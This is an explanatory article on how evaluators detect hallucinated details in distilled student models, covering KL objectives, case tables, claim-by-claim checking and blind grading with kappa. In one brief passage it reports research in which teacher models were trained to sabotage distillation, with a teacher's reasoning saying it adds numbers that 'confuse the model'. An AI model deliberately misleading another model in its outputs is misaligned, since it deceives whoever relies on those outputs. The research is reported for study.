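# Factual errors and hallucinated details in small distilled language models: how evaluators detect them on closed questions

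## Distilled models, closed questions and the kinds of factual error

Knowledge distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it because a small model costs less to run and can fit on modest hardware. The student often picks up the teacher's fluency more readily than its knowledge. For example, it may answer a question about when a bridge opened with a well-formed sentence that gives the wrong year. Evaluators can measure such errors most easily on questions with answers fixed in advance, though the count still depends on how they define a question, an answer and an error.

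### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next one.

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes responses to a large set of prompts and developers train the student to reproduce them, as they would with examples written by people. The training text contains only the tokens the teacher produced, so if the teacher wrote "1932" when "1934" was almost as probable, the text doesn't show that the two were close.

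The teacher's probabilities do carry it, and developers with access to them can train on those instead. At every position in a text, training nudges the student's distribution towards the teacher's. This works most directly when both models share a vocabulary. A common recipe, which He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, set out, mixes two losses:

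$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The text loss falls when the student gives more probability to the actual next token in the training text. The teacher loss falls when the student's distribution moves closer to the teacher's. The student trains only on the text loss at α = 0 and only on the teacher loss at α = 1.

Developers must also choose whether the teacher or the student writes the text on which the two models are compared. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, call the first off-policy distillation and the second on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student drafts a response, mistakes included, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position of that draft. The student is therefore corrected while continuing from its own text, as it must do in use.

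The usual measure of the gap between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It gives different values depending on which model supplies the weights. Write $\pi_T(v)$ and $\pi_S(v)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_{v} \pi_T(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}$$

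It grows large when the student neglects something the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability:

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

It grows large when the student favours something the teacher considers unlikely.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the next token is the year the bridge opened and only three years are possible.

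| | 1932 | 1934 | 1066 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Committed student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, which covers both of the teacher's candidate years but has a one-in-three chance of giving an absurd one. Reverse KL is lower for the committed student, which drops one of the candidates and is nearly certain of the other, although the teacher was unsure. Neither formula includes the year the bridge actually opened, so both favor agreement with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

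Practitioners often pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's own. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the KL direction and the source of the text are separate choices, and that all four combinations are possible. A label such as "on-policy distillation" therefore doesn't specify the KL direction.

### Three forms of closed question

A closed question, such as "Who painted *Guernica*?", has one or a few short answers that an evaluator can check. "Tell me about Picasso" is not closed, because a good reply could contain dozens of different claims. Closed questions come in three forms, and a model's score on one form is a poor guide to its score on the others.

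In closed-book recall, the model receives only the question and must answer from its parameters, the numbers set during training. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which tested models of several sizes on questions without an article to see how much they had stored. If the evaluator supplies a passage containing the answer, the task becomes reading comprehension. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list of options that includes the right answer.

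The labels "open" and "closed" are easy to misread. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, sorted user prompts into categories that included "Open QA" and "Closed QA". Later instruction datasets borrowed the scheme, including Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and responses from employees of the software company Databricks. A typical "closed_qa" record in Dolly pairs a question about when Virgin Australia started operating with a passage that contains the date. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines "Open QA" as questions without options whose answers do not appear in the prompt. By that definition, "Who painted *Guernica*?", asked on its own, is an "open" question, although it is closed-book and has exactly one answer.

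Readers of research on distilled models will encounter the labels "open QA" and "closed QA" because researchers test these models on Dolly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its test examples a question asking for the name of the largest red-light district in Amsterdam, labeled open QA, and one asking for the old name of the Go Between Bridge, labeled closed QA. Both questions have a short, checkable answer, and their wording doesn't explain why the labels differ.

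*NanoKnow* (2026) tested a series of small models on the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Every model was much more accurate with the passage, and the smallest models had the largest relative gains. A distilled model can therefore appear accurate on "closed QA", where the passage is supplied, but recall very few facts without one.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, and a model may recognise a name that it could never have produced itself. It also has no chance to misspell the name. He et al. group open-ended recall and multiple-choice knowledge separately in their distillation experiments. The separation is justified because one of their student models improved on multiple choice while losing a little recall. Closed-book recall matters most for hallucinated details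 because the model has to supply every name and number in the response.

### Correct, wrong and abstained

The reference answer is the answer, or list of accepted answers, against which an evaluator scores a response. The reliability of the score depends on how carefully people prepare these answers. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes how one person wrote each question and answer, a second answered it independently, and only questions with matching answers were kept. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and disagreed with the reference 5.6% of the time. About half of those disagreements came from faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or conflicting websites, and OpenAI estimates the error rate of the whole set at roughly 3%. That rate is negligible for a student model that gets most questions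 wrong, but it starts to matter for models with scores near the top of the scale.

An evaluator uses the reference answer to sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is also wrong because the extra name contradicts the reference. Advice to look the answer up online is an abstention.

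Leaving out abstentions can hide large differences in how often models give false answers. Suppose two student models each answer 20 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gets the other 80 wrong, while the second gets 30 wrong and abstains on 50, they have the same accuracy, but the first has given well over twice as many false answers.

Evaluators disagree about how to classify a hedged wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe van Dijk." OpenAI counts it as incorrect despite the hedge. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, a benchmark of Arabic questions, count it as an error but not as a hallucination, because the model has not presented the claim as fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a confident falsehood is more dangerous than a hedged one because nothing warns the reader to check it, so a figure that combines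 the two hides what people most need to know. Their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues also test whether a wrong answer persists when the prompt or sampling settings change. If some paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model could access the fact but the original prompt didn't elicit it. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The confabulation label depends on how many variations the evaluator tried, since an eleventh paraphrase might succeed where ten failed. Even so, repeated testing helps distinguish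 a student model that lacks a fact from one that failed to retrieve it, which a single question cannot do.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, so they count as hallucinations under either definition. The definitions differ only on the remaining quarter, which were hedged. Hedges were also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, as were 40.2% of unhedged ones. It is sensible to count every wrong answer as wrong and report the hedged ones separately, so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

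### Kinds of factual error

A hallucinated detail is a specific false or unsupported statement that a response presents as fact, and it can take several forms. The responses in this table are invented examples.

| Kind of error | Question | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | "Elizabeth Gaskell wrote *Middlemarch*." |
| Invented number | How many keys does a standard piano have? | 88 | "A standard piano has 94 keys." |
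| Wrong date | In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987." |
| Garbled name | Which Polish poet won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Literature? | Wisława Szymborska | "Wislana Szymborowska won it." |
| False detail added to a correct answer | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | "Canberra, which British settlers founded in 1788." |

Some errors fit more than one category. A garbled name is one whose spelling or parts are wrong, whether or not a reader can still tell who is meant. Most readers who know Szymborska's work would recognise her in the table. But a response that drops "Quincy" from "John Quincy Adams" names his father, who was also an American president, so an evaluator could reasonably classify the error as either a garbled name or a wrong entity.

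False details added to correct answers are the easiest errors to miss. Under SimpleQA's rule, a response is correct if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. The Canberra response therefore passes, even though it gives the wrong date for the city's founding, which was in 1913. Alansari and Luqman also leave such a response out of their main hallucination count, but they mark the false words separately as a partial hallucination. An evaluator who records only whether an answer is correct or wrong will miss these errors, and a student model that writes longer answers has more chances to make them.

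### Why a student answers without the fact

Size is part of the explanation. A model can apply a skill such as arithmetic to endless new cases, but it has to store the founding year of a particular museum because the year can't be derived from anything else. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that storing such a year takes about 9 bits, even if it is known to fall between 1500 and 2025. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a student with one billion parameters can hold about 3.6 billion bits, compared with 28.8 billion for a teacher with eight billion parameters. The exact relationship between parameters and capacity is disputed. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that the number of facts a model can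 store grows faster than its number of parameters. If so, a student with an eighth of its teacher's parameters can store less than an eighth as many facts.

Li tested 93 released models on up to 1,400 mostly obscure facts and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no detectably better than older ones of the same size, so improved training methods had not made up for missing capacity. How often a topic appears in the training data matters too. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references and found that model size and the volume of literature on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models. The smallest models tended to invent references with authors, year, title and journal in the right places, because that format is easy to learn when every example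 repeats it, but with no real publication behind them.

When a teacher's response states a fact that the student model has not stored, the student learns to give that kind of answer even when it doesn't know the facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Stick to What You Know*, using a model with four billion parameters. They had a stronger model remove selected claims from human-written responses, which let them vary the share of the remaining factual claims that the small model could already recall. After training on recallable claims only, the small model declined 214 of 500 requests for a biography, and the evidence supported 51.8% of what it wrote. After training on claims it could not recall, it declined 4 requests, and the evidence supported 39.1%. Both training sets contained the same number of refusals. The number of claims per response did differ, which leaves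 some room for another explanation, but the difference in refusals is very large.

Other mechanisms may contribute. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) proposes that some teacher models learn to guess because reinforcement learning rewards them for right answers, and that students inherit the habit. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that learning new facts can make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. After one model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A student might therefore lose facts during distillation that it knew beforehand.

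## Comparing selected answers with the reference one by one

The most direct way to find a wrong name or an invented number is to put a student's response beside the reference answer and read both. Many distillation papers print a few such comparisons in a table, with the question at the top, the reference answer below it, and then a row for each student's response. The response from the paper's own method usually comes last.

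### From single examples to case tables

An early example comes from Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In their announcement, *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) show the model naming Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania. They add that Dar es Salaam is the country's largest city and was its capital until 1974. An accuracy score would record only a wrong answer, but a reader can see that the model named the former capital.

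The same announcement reports a blind comparison in which Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher, text-davinci-003, won 89. That result doesn't indicate a problem with facts, but Taori and colleagues wrote that hallucination seemed common in Alpaca, even compared with text-davinci-003. They gave no count and didn't show how text-davinci-003 or the original LLaMA answered the Tanzania question, so we can't tell from the example whether distillation caused the mistake.

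*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares several students on each question. Its method trains a student with reverse KL on text written mostly by the student. In one of its two cases, the students must list the attributes of a Samsung solid-state drive from its shop title. The undistilled control gives a maximum speed of 3500 MB/s, and a student trained on the teacher's text gives the color as black, but the title contains neither a speed nor a color. The MiniLLM student gives the color as "980 PRO", which is the product's name. A variant of MiniLLM changes "M.2" to "M.II" and ends its answer with a product code, AP1500K, that is not in the title.

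According to the caption, MiniLLM's responses are more detailed and accurate. The table has no reference answer, so readers have to check that against the title themselves, and "color: 980 PRO" seems inaccurate. The control model, which never had a teacher, invented a speed, so this kind of error can occur without distillation.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) prints five cases, all with reference answers. It proposes DRKL, a variant of reverse KL, and compares it with nine other training objectives. The student is always OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the teacher is OPT-6.7B. The questions come from Unnatural Instructions, a test set written largely by a language model. One question gives a sentence about school detentions and asks for its proper nouns in order. Some of the responses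 follow.

| Training objective | Response | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Toby, Mr. Krebs, Mrs. Dvorak | |
| DRKL | Toby, Mr. Krebs, Mrs. Dvorak | Nothing |
| DKD | Toby, Mrs. Dvorak, Mr. Krebs | Order |
| Reverse KL | Toby, Mrs. Dvorak, Mr. Krebs, Class | Order, and one word that is not a name |
| Symmetric KL | Toby, Mrs. Dvorak | One name missing |
| Jensen–Shannon | A retelling of the story that mentions "Mr. Krabs" | Garbled name |
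| Skewed reverse KL | A long paragraph with "Dvorac", "Dvorack" and "Dvoraken", plus a Mr. Bacon and a Mr. Schmidt | Garbled names and invented people |

The prompt contained the correct spellings, so the student model produced "Dvoraken" either because it failed to copy the name or because it drifted into a story and stopped using the name as given. A fact the model never stored might explain a garbled name in closed-book recall, but it can't explain this one.

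Another case supplies a passage stating that the United States has fifty states, but the reverse KL student's answer puts the number between 50 and 100. The symmetric KL student's answer to the same passage replaces Florida and Tallahassee with Georgia and Atlanta. Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, so the claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it. Whether this counts as a hallucinated detail depends on whether the grader checks it against the passage or against real-world facts, and case tables rarely specify which.

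The reference answer can be doubtful too. In the item about the fifty states, the task is to write a question about different names for the same thing. The reference is "What is the capital of the United States of America?", which has nothing to do with different names and can't be answered from the passage. The Jensen–Shannon student's output is a question about what distinguishes Sacramento from Tallahassee, which isn't obviously worse but doesn't match the reference.

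### How much a few perfect answers prove

In four of the five cases, DRKL's response is identical to the reference apart from line breaks. None of the other nine students ever matches the reference. Luong and colleagues also describe DRKL's response in the remaining case as correct. They don't explain how they chose the cases.

Their own scores show that the cases are not typical. They use ROUGE-L, which measures how long a sequence of words the response and reference share in the same order. An identical response scores 100. On Unnatural Instructions, the DRKL student averages 29.84. With that average, at most 29.84% of its responses can be perfect, even if all the rest score zero. Four questions drawn at random from the same set would therefore all receive perfect responses with a probability of at most

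$$0.2984^4 \approx 0.008$$

or less than 1%. The forward KL student averages 26.82 on that set. The real difference between the two is about three points, and the case table makes it look like the difference between a model that works and one that doesn't.

Selection can create such a contrast even when there is no difference at all. Suppose ten students are equally good, and each has an independent 30% chance of matching the reference on any question. In a set of 10,000 questions, the number on which one particular student matches and the other nine fail would be about

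$$10{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^9 \approx 121$$

An author could fill many pages with selected comparisons. These can mislead even if the author doesn't intend it, because someone looking for a clear illustration of a method's advantage will naturally pass over the questions where another method did better.

The tables also show only one response per student. Luong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both sample responses at random from the student's probabilities and average their scores over five random seeds. A single printed response could therefore be the student's usual answer or one it gave under only one of the five seeds. Printing all five responses would take more space, but it would show whether a student writes "Krabs" reliably or did so only once.

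*Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong and Chen, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, shows that tuning the distillation temperature can also change the ranking behind such a table. This setting divides the scores of both models before they become probabilities, and a value above 1 flattens the teacher's distribution so that its less likely tokens carry more weight in training. With a tuned temperature, forward KL rises from 26.82 to 31.43 on Unnatural Instructions and overtakes DRKL's 29.84. It also beats DRKL on the other two test sets in the main comparison, by about half a point on Dolly and two points on Super-Natural Instructions. Luong and Chen report no tuned version of DRKL, so this doesn't settle which objective is best. Average scores also can't show whether the printed responses would have changed, but they do suggest that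 some of the contrast in a case table may come from a training setting that the table doesn't mention.

Researchers also put case tables together by hand and sometimes make mistakes. In the DRKL paper, one question asks students to put three statements about a falling glass in order, and another asks them to complete a sentence about an invitation to coffee. In the row for a method called AB, the response to the glass question is a remark about not wanting to go to Starbucks, and the response to the coffee question is about the falling glass. The two responses were almost certainly swapped, which makes AB look incoherent. Anyone could miss an error like this, though someone would probably have noticed it sooner in the row labeled "Ours". People who know which model wrote which response tend to read their own model's output more charitably, which may also be why "color: 980 PRO" went unnoticed.

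Even a careful selection of answers would not give an error rate, because two or five cases are far too few and are not a random sample.

### Choosing cases by a rule

*Distillation Traps and Guards* chooses its cases in a more disciplined way. Its researchers asked each student the same questions before and after distillation, then read only the cases that the student had solved by majority vote before distillation and failed afterwards. This excludes errors the student was already making, which are the most likely to be mistaken for effects of distillation. It also prevents the researchers from choosing the questions themselves.

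The researchers read a first set of responses themselves and sorted the failures into types. They then used a grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for similar cases, revised the types, and repeated these steps. They found three recurring types of failure in student models from two families, Gemma and Qwen.

The error type closest to hallucinated details is what the paper calls extrinsic hallucination, a fluent and confident answer that is factually wrong or makes no sense. In the paper, it appears most often on questions that depend on stored knowledge. The proposed sign is a large gap between two scores based on 16 sampled responses per question: the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, and the share on which at least one response is right. A large gap suggests that the correct answer is still among the student's guesses.

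The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students already had it before distillation. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the Gemma student's gap was 33 points before distillation and 34 afterwards. On MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice set, it shrank from 37 points to 26. The Qwen student shows the same pattern. Multiple choice also inflates the second score, because with ten options, 16 blind guesses would include the right one about 81% of the time.

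In what the researchers call intrinsic hallucination, the student reaches the right answer, begins an unnecessary check with words such as "Wait, let me verify", and ends with a wrong one. (Most researchers use the term for text that contradicts a supplied source.) To test whether the partial response caused the error, the researchers had the teacher continue from the same text. The teacher kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. They conclude that the student had the knowledge but that distillation had made it unstable. The first part seems right, since the student had already written the correct answer. A better test of the second part would give the partial response to the student as it was before distillation, because a larger model might keep an answer that a small one would lose whether or not it had been distilled.

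The remaining mode, local degradation, covers students that repeat a phrase until they run out of space or drift away from the requested format. In one sample question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. A Llama student works out that nine eggs are left to sell, then writes variations on "To find out how much" without finishing. A grader who looks only for a final answer would mark this wrong, just like an invented number, even though the student counted the remaining eggs correctly.

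There are no counts for the three modes, so we can't tell which was most common. Asking a grader model for similar cases will find more examples of the modes already listed, but could easily miss a rare fourth one.

A bigger reason for caution about applying these results to ordinary students is that the researchers deliberately trained the teachers to be hard to learn from. They rewarded each teacher for staying accurate while moving its probabilities away from those of a small model. The students' accuracy then fell sharply. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set of everyday questions, the Gemma student fell from 69% to 28%, while a Gemma student of the same size with an ordinary teacher scored about 71%. The selection rule can be reused for ordinary distillation, but the modes found with it here may partly result from the way the teachers were trained.

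Anyone who reuses the rule should also read the questions that the student got wrong before and right afterwards. Sampling alone will change some results in each direction, so a reader who sees only the losses will think the student got worse even if it improved overall.

### Splitting a response into claims

Reading a response as a whole makes it easy to stop at the first thing that matches the reference. A more careful procedure splits the response into separate claims and gives each one a verdict. Suppose a student receives the question "What is the capital of Tanzania?", for which the reference answer is "Dodoma", and gives this invented response:

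> The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, which replaced Dar es Salaam in 1986. Julius Nyerwere's government chose the city, which lies 90 kilometres from Dar es Salaam.

The grader lists the claims in each selected answer, compares each one with the reference answer, looks up any the reference doesn't cover, and tags the errors by type.

| Claim | In the reference? | Result of the check | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
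| Dodoma is the capital | Yes | Correct | |
| It replaced Dar es Salaam | No | Correct | |
| The change came in 1986 | No | False: Tanzania decided on the move in the 1970s, and parliament moved in 1996 | Wrong date |
| Julius Nyerwere's government chose it | No | True of Julius Nyerere's government | Garbled name |
| It lies 90 km from Dar es Salaam | No | False: the distance is about 400 km | Invented number |

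The reference answer covers only one of the response's five claims, and that claim is correct, so the response passes under SimpleQA's rule, as the Canberra example did. All three errors are in claims the reference doesn't cover, and the grader can find them only by looking those claims up. A longer or more careful reference answer wouldn't solve this, because its writer couldn't foresee every detail a student might add.

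Even when graders look up an answer, the verdict can depend on the source and on how they interpret the claim. Taori and colleagues give 1974 as the year in which Dodoma replaced Dar es Salaam, but the ruling party made the decision in 1973, and parliament didn't move until 1996. The year 1986 is wrong on any reading, but a student that wrote "1996" would pass with one grader and fail with another. Graders therefore need to record which source they used and how they interpreted the claim. They also need a verdict for claims they can neither confirm nor refute, because failing to find a source is weaker evidence of an error than finding one that contradicts the claim.

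The total also depends on how the grader splits the response into claims. Here, three of five claims are wrong, but a grader who treats "replaced Dar es Salaam in 1986" as one claim would count three wrong out of four. The list of errors is the same either way, but percentages of false claims are comparable only between responses that graders split by the same rules.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) applies this comparison on a larger scale, to 4,000 responses in Arabic. Annotators marked the exact words that were wrong and labeled each error by type. The types fall into two groups: contradictions, such as a wrong person or number, which conflict with a verified answer, and fabrications, which are people or events that don't appear in the verified sources. A grader can establish a contradiction from one source, but has to search for a fabricated detail and find nothing. The annotators found 2,419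 errors in 1,789 faulty responses, and 22.1% of those responses contained more than one. A grader who recorded only one error per response would have missed about a quarter of the total.

Evaluators can also count tagged errors by type. *FactNet* (2026) tested language models on 2,000 facts without supplying any documents. Among the false answers, 34% confused related entities with similar names, 28% gave the wrong date (such as a death date for a birth date), and 24% gave a wrong number in the right units. The remaining 14% had no clear source of confusion. These shares partly reflect the test's design, which gave equal space to dates, relations, quantities and geography, and the models were not distilled students. Still, the results suggest that most wrong answers are closely related to the right one, as Dar es Salaam was.

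Checking claims one by one can distinguish effects that a single score would combine. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) split key points into single facts and checked them against the summaries of distilled students. Distillation reduced omissions at every student size, but it also increased factual errors in the smallest student, which had 0.6 billion parameters, with either of two teachers. The task was summarization, not closed questions, but a student that adds details to a short answer also risks adding errors.

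### Errors that no metric was built to catch

Every automatic score is based on a guess about which errors can occur. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) states that ROUGE-L does not detect hallucination and adds a separate factuality grade, because a response with one wrong year can share every other word with the reference. Someone had to read responses to discover this problem. Reading responses also showed, in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), that one student model followed the required format perfectly but retrieved wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135.

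Reading individual responses can reveal errors that no one would have designed a metric for in advance, as the samples in *Distillation Traps and Guards* show. One of the sabotaged teachers, based on Qwen3-8B, answers the question about Janet's eggs correctly, so a scorer that checks only the final answer would pass it. Its written reasoning, however, discusses adding extra numbers that leave the answer unchanged "but confuse the model". On the same question, a sabotaged Llama teacher invents a 10% income tax and arrives at $16.20.

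Once a reader has found a type of error, they can often write a check for it and run it on every response. For questions with a supplied passage, a short script could flag each capitalized word in the response that does not occur in the passage. It would have caught Dvoraken, Mr. Bacon and Atlanta. It would also have flagged many harmless words at the start of sentences, so someone would still have to read through the flagged words.

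## Blind human grading of a random sample

To measure how often a student model makes mistakes, people have to grade a random sample of responses without knowing which model wrote each one. Case tables can't show this rate because their examples are hand-picked. Human grading takes time, and small samples leave wide margins of error, but it is still the most direct count of wrong answers available. Researchers also use these human labels to check automatic graders.

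### The grading protocol

Before reading any responses, the evaluator draws questions at random from the whole test set and records the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. Every student model then answers the same questions.

*CrossHallu* (2026) had people grade 180 responses, without seeing the automatic grader's labels, to check those labels. The researchers sampled at random with a fixed seed, but drew equal numbers of responses that the automatic grader had marked as hallucinated and as sound. This gave them plenty of both kinds for checking the grader. However, the share of errors in the sample doesn't show how often the models go wrong, since about half the sample would be faulty even if errors were rare. To estimate that rate, the evaluator would have to weight each group by its share of the full set.

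The evaluator then removes the model names and shuffles the responses from all the students. Blinding is rarely perfect, because a grader soon learns to recognise a student that always answers in one word. *Wrong with Confidence* compared complete questions with versions that left out a key name, and its scoring sheets hid both the model and the version. A grader could still recognise the incomplete version from a question like "Of which tribe was this chief?", where Geronimo's name was missing.

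Graders also need written rules, with examples, before they start. *HalluVerse25* (2025), a multilingual collection of sentences with planted errors, gave its two annotators for each language a 45-minute training session and a protocol that illustrated each type of error. For closed questions, the rules should cover how to grade the answers that graders will dispute, such as hedged answers, answers with misspelled names, and correct answers with a false detail attached.

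Two graders then work separately, and a third person decides the cases they disagree on. The *HalluVerse25* annotators instead discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. This takes fewer resources, but the more confident person may prevail. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, disputed cases went back to a subject expert, which makes sense when a dispute depends on subject knowledge rather than on how to interpret a rule.

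Graders need permission to look facts up, because reference answers can be wrong. One reference answer in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles. A model answered eight, which is correct. A grader who could consult only the reference would have marked the model's answer as a factual error.

### How people labeled the HalluScore responses

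For the Arabic benchmark HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman asked each of 17 models 827 questions and requested short answers. People then labeled all 14,059 responses.

| What the response does | Label |
|---|---|
| Contradicts verified facts | Factual hallucination |
| Invents a fact to answer an unanswerable question | Factual hallucination |
| Presents a claim as something "many people believe" | Factual hallucination |
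| Misinterprets the question | Faithfulness hallucination |
| Says "I don't know" or answers cautiously | No hallucination |
| Gives the correct answer in clumsy language | No hallucination |
| Gives the correct answer with a false detail | No hallucination, but the annotator records the false words |

Without written rules, two careful graders could easily disagree about some of these cases. For example, "many people believe" softens a claim much as "perhaps" does, but an answer that uses it is graded as a hallucination, while a cautious answer is not.

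One question is about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The model Allam answered "In the year 1945", and the annotators labeled this a hallucination. The year is right, but the response doesn't correct the false premise about the university. A grader who compared only the years would have missed this error.

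Factual hallucination rates ranged from 25.15% for GPT-5 to 85.01% for Noon, an Arabic model with seven billion parameters. The four Arabic models, which have six to ten billion parameters, had rates between 69% and 85%. Size can't fully explain these rates, because OpenAI's o3 hallucinated in 80.05% of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 46.43%. The o3 rate is odd enough to justify rechecking its responses.

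These rates don't estimate how often the models hallucinate on ordinary questions. Alansari and Luqman first tried 1,153 candidate questions on the same 17 models and dropped every question on which two or fewer models hallucinated, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more, modeled on the patterns that had caused hallucinations. Labeling every response avoids selection among responses, but the question filter had already removed most of the easy questions. It also excluded mistakes peculiar to a single model, because it dropped any question that only one model got wrong.

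The column for false details attached to correct answers is wrongly labeled with a percent sign. Its highest value is 0.04, for Grok 4, and 0.04% of 827 responses would be a third of one response. The values must therefore be proportions, so Grok 4 added false details to about 4% of its responses, or roughly 33. Among the more accurate models, those that wrote longer answers tended to do this more often. Claude Opus averaged about 25 words and had a rate of 3%, compared with eight words and 1% for GPT-5.

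Alansari and Luqman don't say whether the annotators could see which model had written each response. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a competition that used the same data, reports that two people labeled the responses and that their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

### What Cohen's kappa measures

Two graders will agree on many responses by luck, especially if most responses are wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of responses on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of "correct" and "wrong" verdicts at random. Then

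$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders mark 100 responses from a student model.

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Grader A: wrong | 6 | 65 | 71 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 25 + 65 = 90 of the 100 responses, so $p_o = 0.90$. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.29 × 0.31 of the responses and "wrong" on 0.71 × 0.69 of them, so $p_e \approx 0.58$. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76. By a common convention, values from 0.60 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect. The *HalluVerse25* annotators reached 0.72 for Arabic, 0.75 for English and 0.81 for Turkish.

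Kappa can be low when a student model is very weak, even if the graders agree on most responses. Suppose two graders both mark 88 of 100 responses wrong and 2 correct, and disagree on the other 10, with each grader marking 5 of those correct. They agree on 90% of responses, but chance alone would produce 87% agreement, so kappa is only 0.23. It is low because the sample has too few correct answers to show whether the graders can recognise one, not because they were careless. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw agreement, or the whole table, beside kappa. Some also report the AC1 coefficient, which is less sensitive to this kind of imbalance and would be about 0.89 here.

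Finer labels also lower agreement. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, kappa was 0.92 for whether a response contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the detailed type. The researchers calculated these figures before the experts settled their disputes, which would have removed any disagreement. However, the second group of annotators reviewed records that already carried labels. People are more likely to accept an existing label than to choose the same one independently, so the figures may somewhat overstate agreement.

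High agreement can also mean that both graders made the same mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two graders both scored 600 of the 5,620 responses. On the 120 that answered factual questions, they agreed 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.853. Under the rules, a reply that only asked for missing information counted as an abstention, but both graders had been marking such replies as wrong, including all 19 in the shared sample. The researchers noticed this when they compared the labels with the rules, and changed 247 labels across the full set. Until then, the models' error rates had included many requests for clarification. Reading a few responses under each label before calculating anything would catch most mistakes of this kind.

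The same raters had more trouble agreeing on how certain a response sounded, with an initial kappa of 0.498. They reread the definitions, scored the responses again, and agreed on all 359. Perfect agreement about tone is surprising, and rescoring the same responses is a weak test of whether the definitions had become clear, so it would have been better to score new ones.

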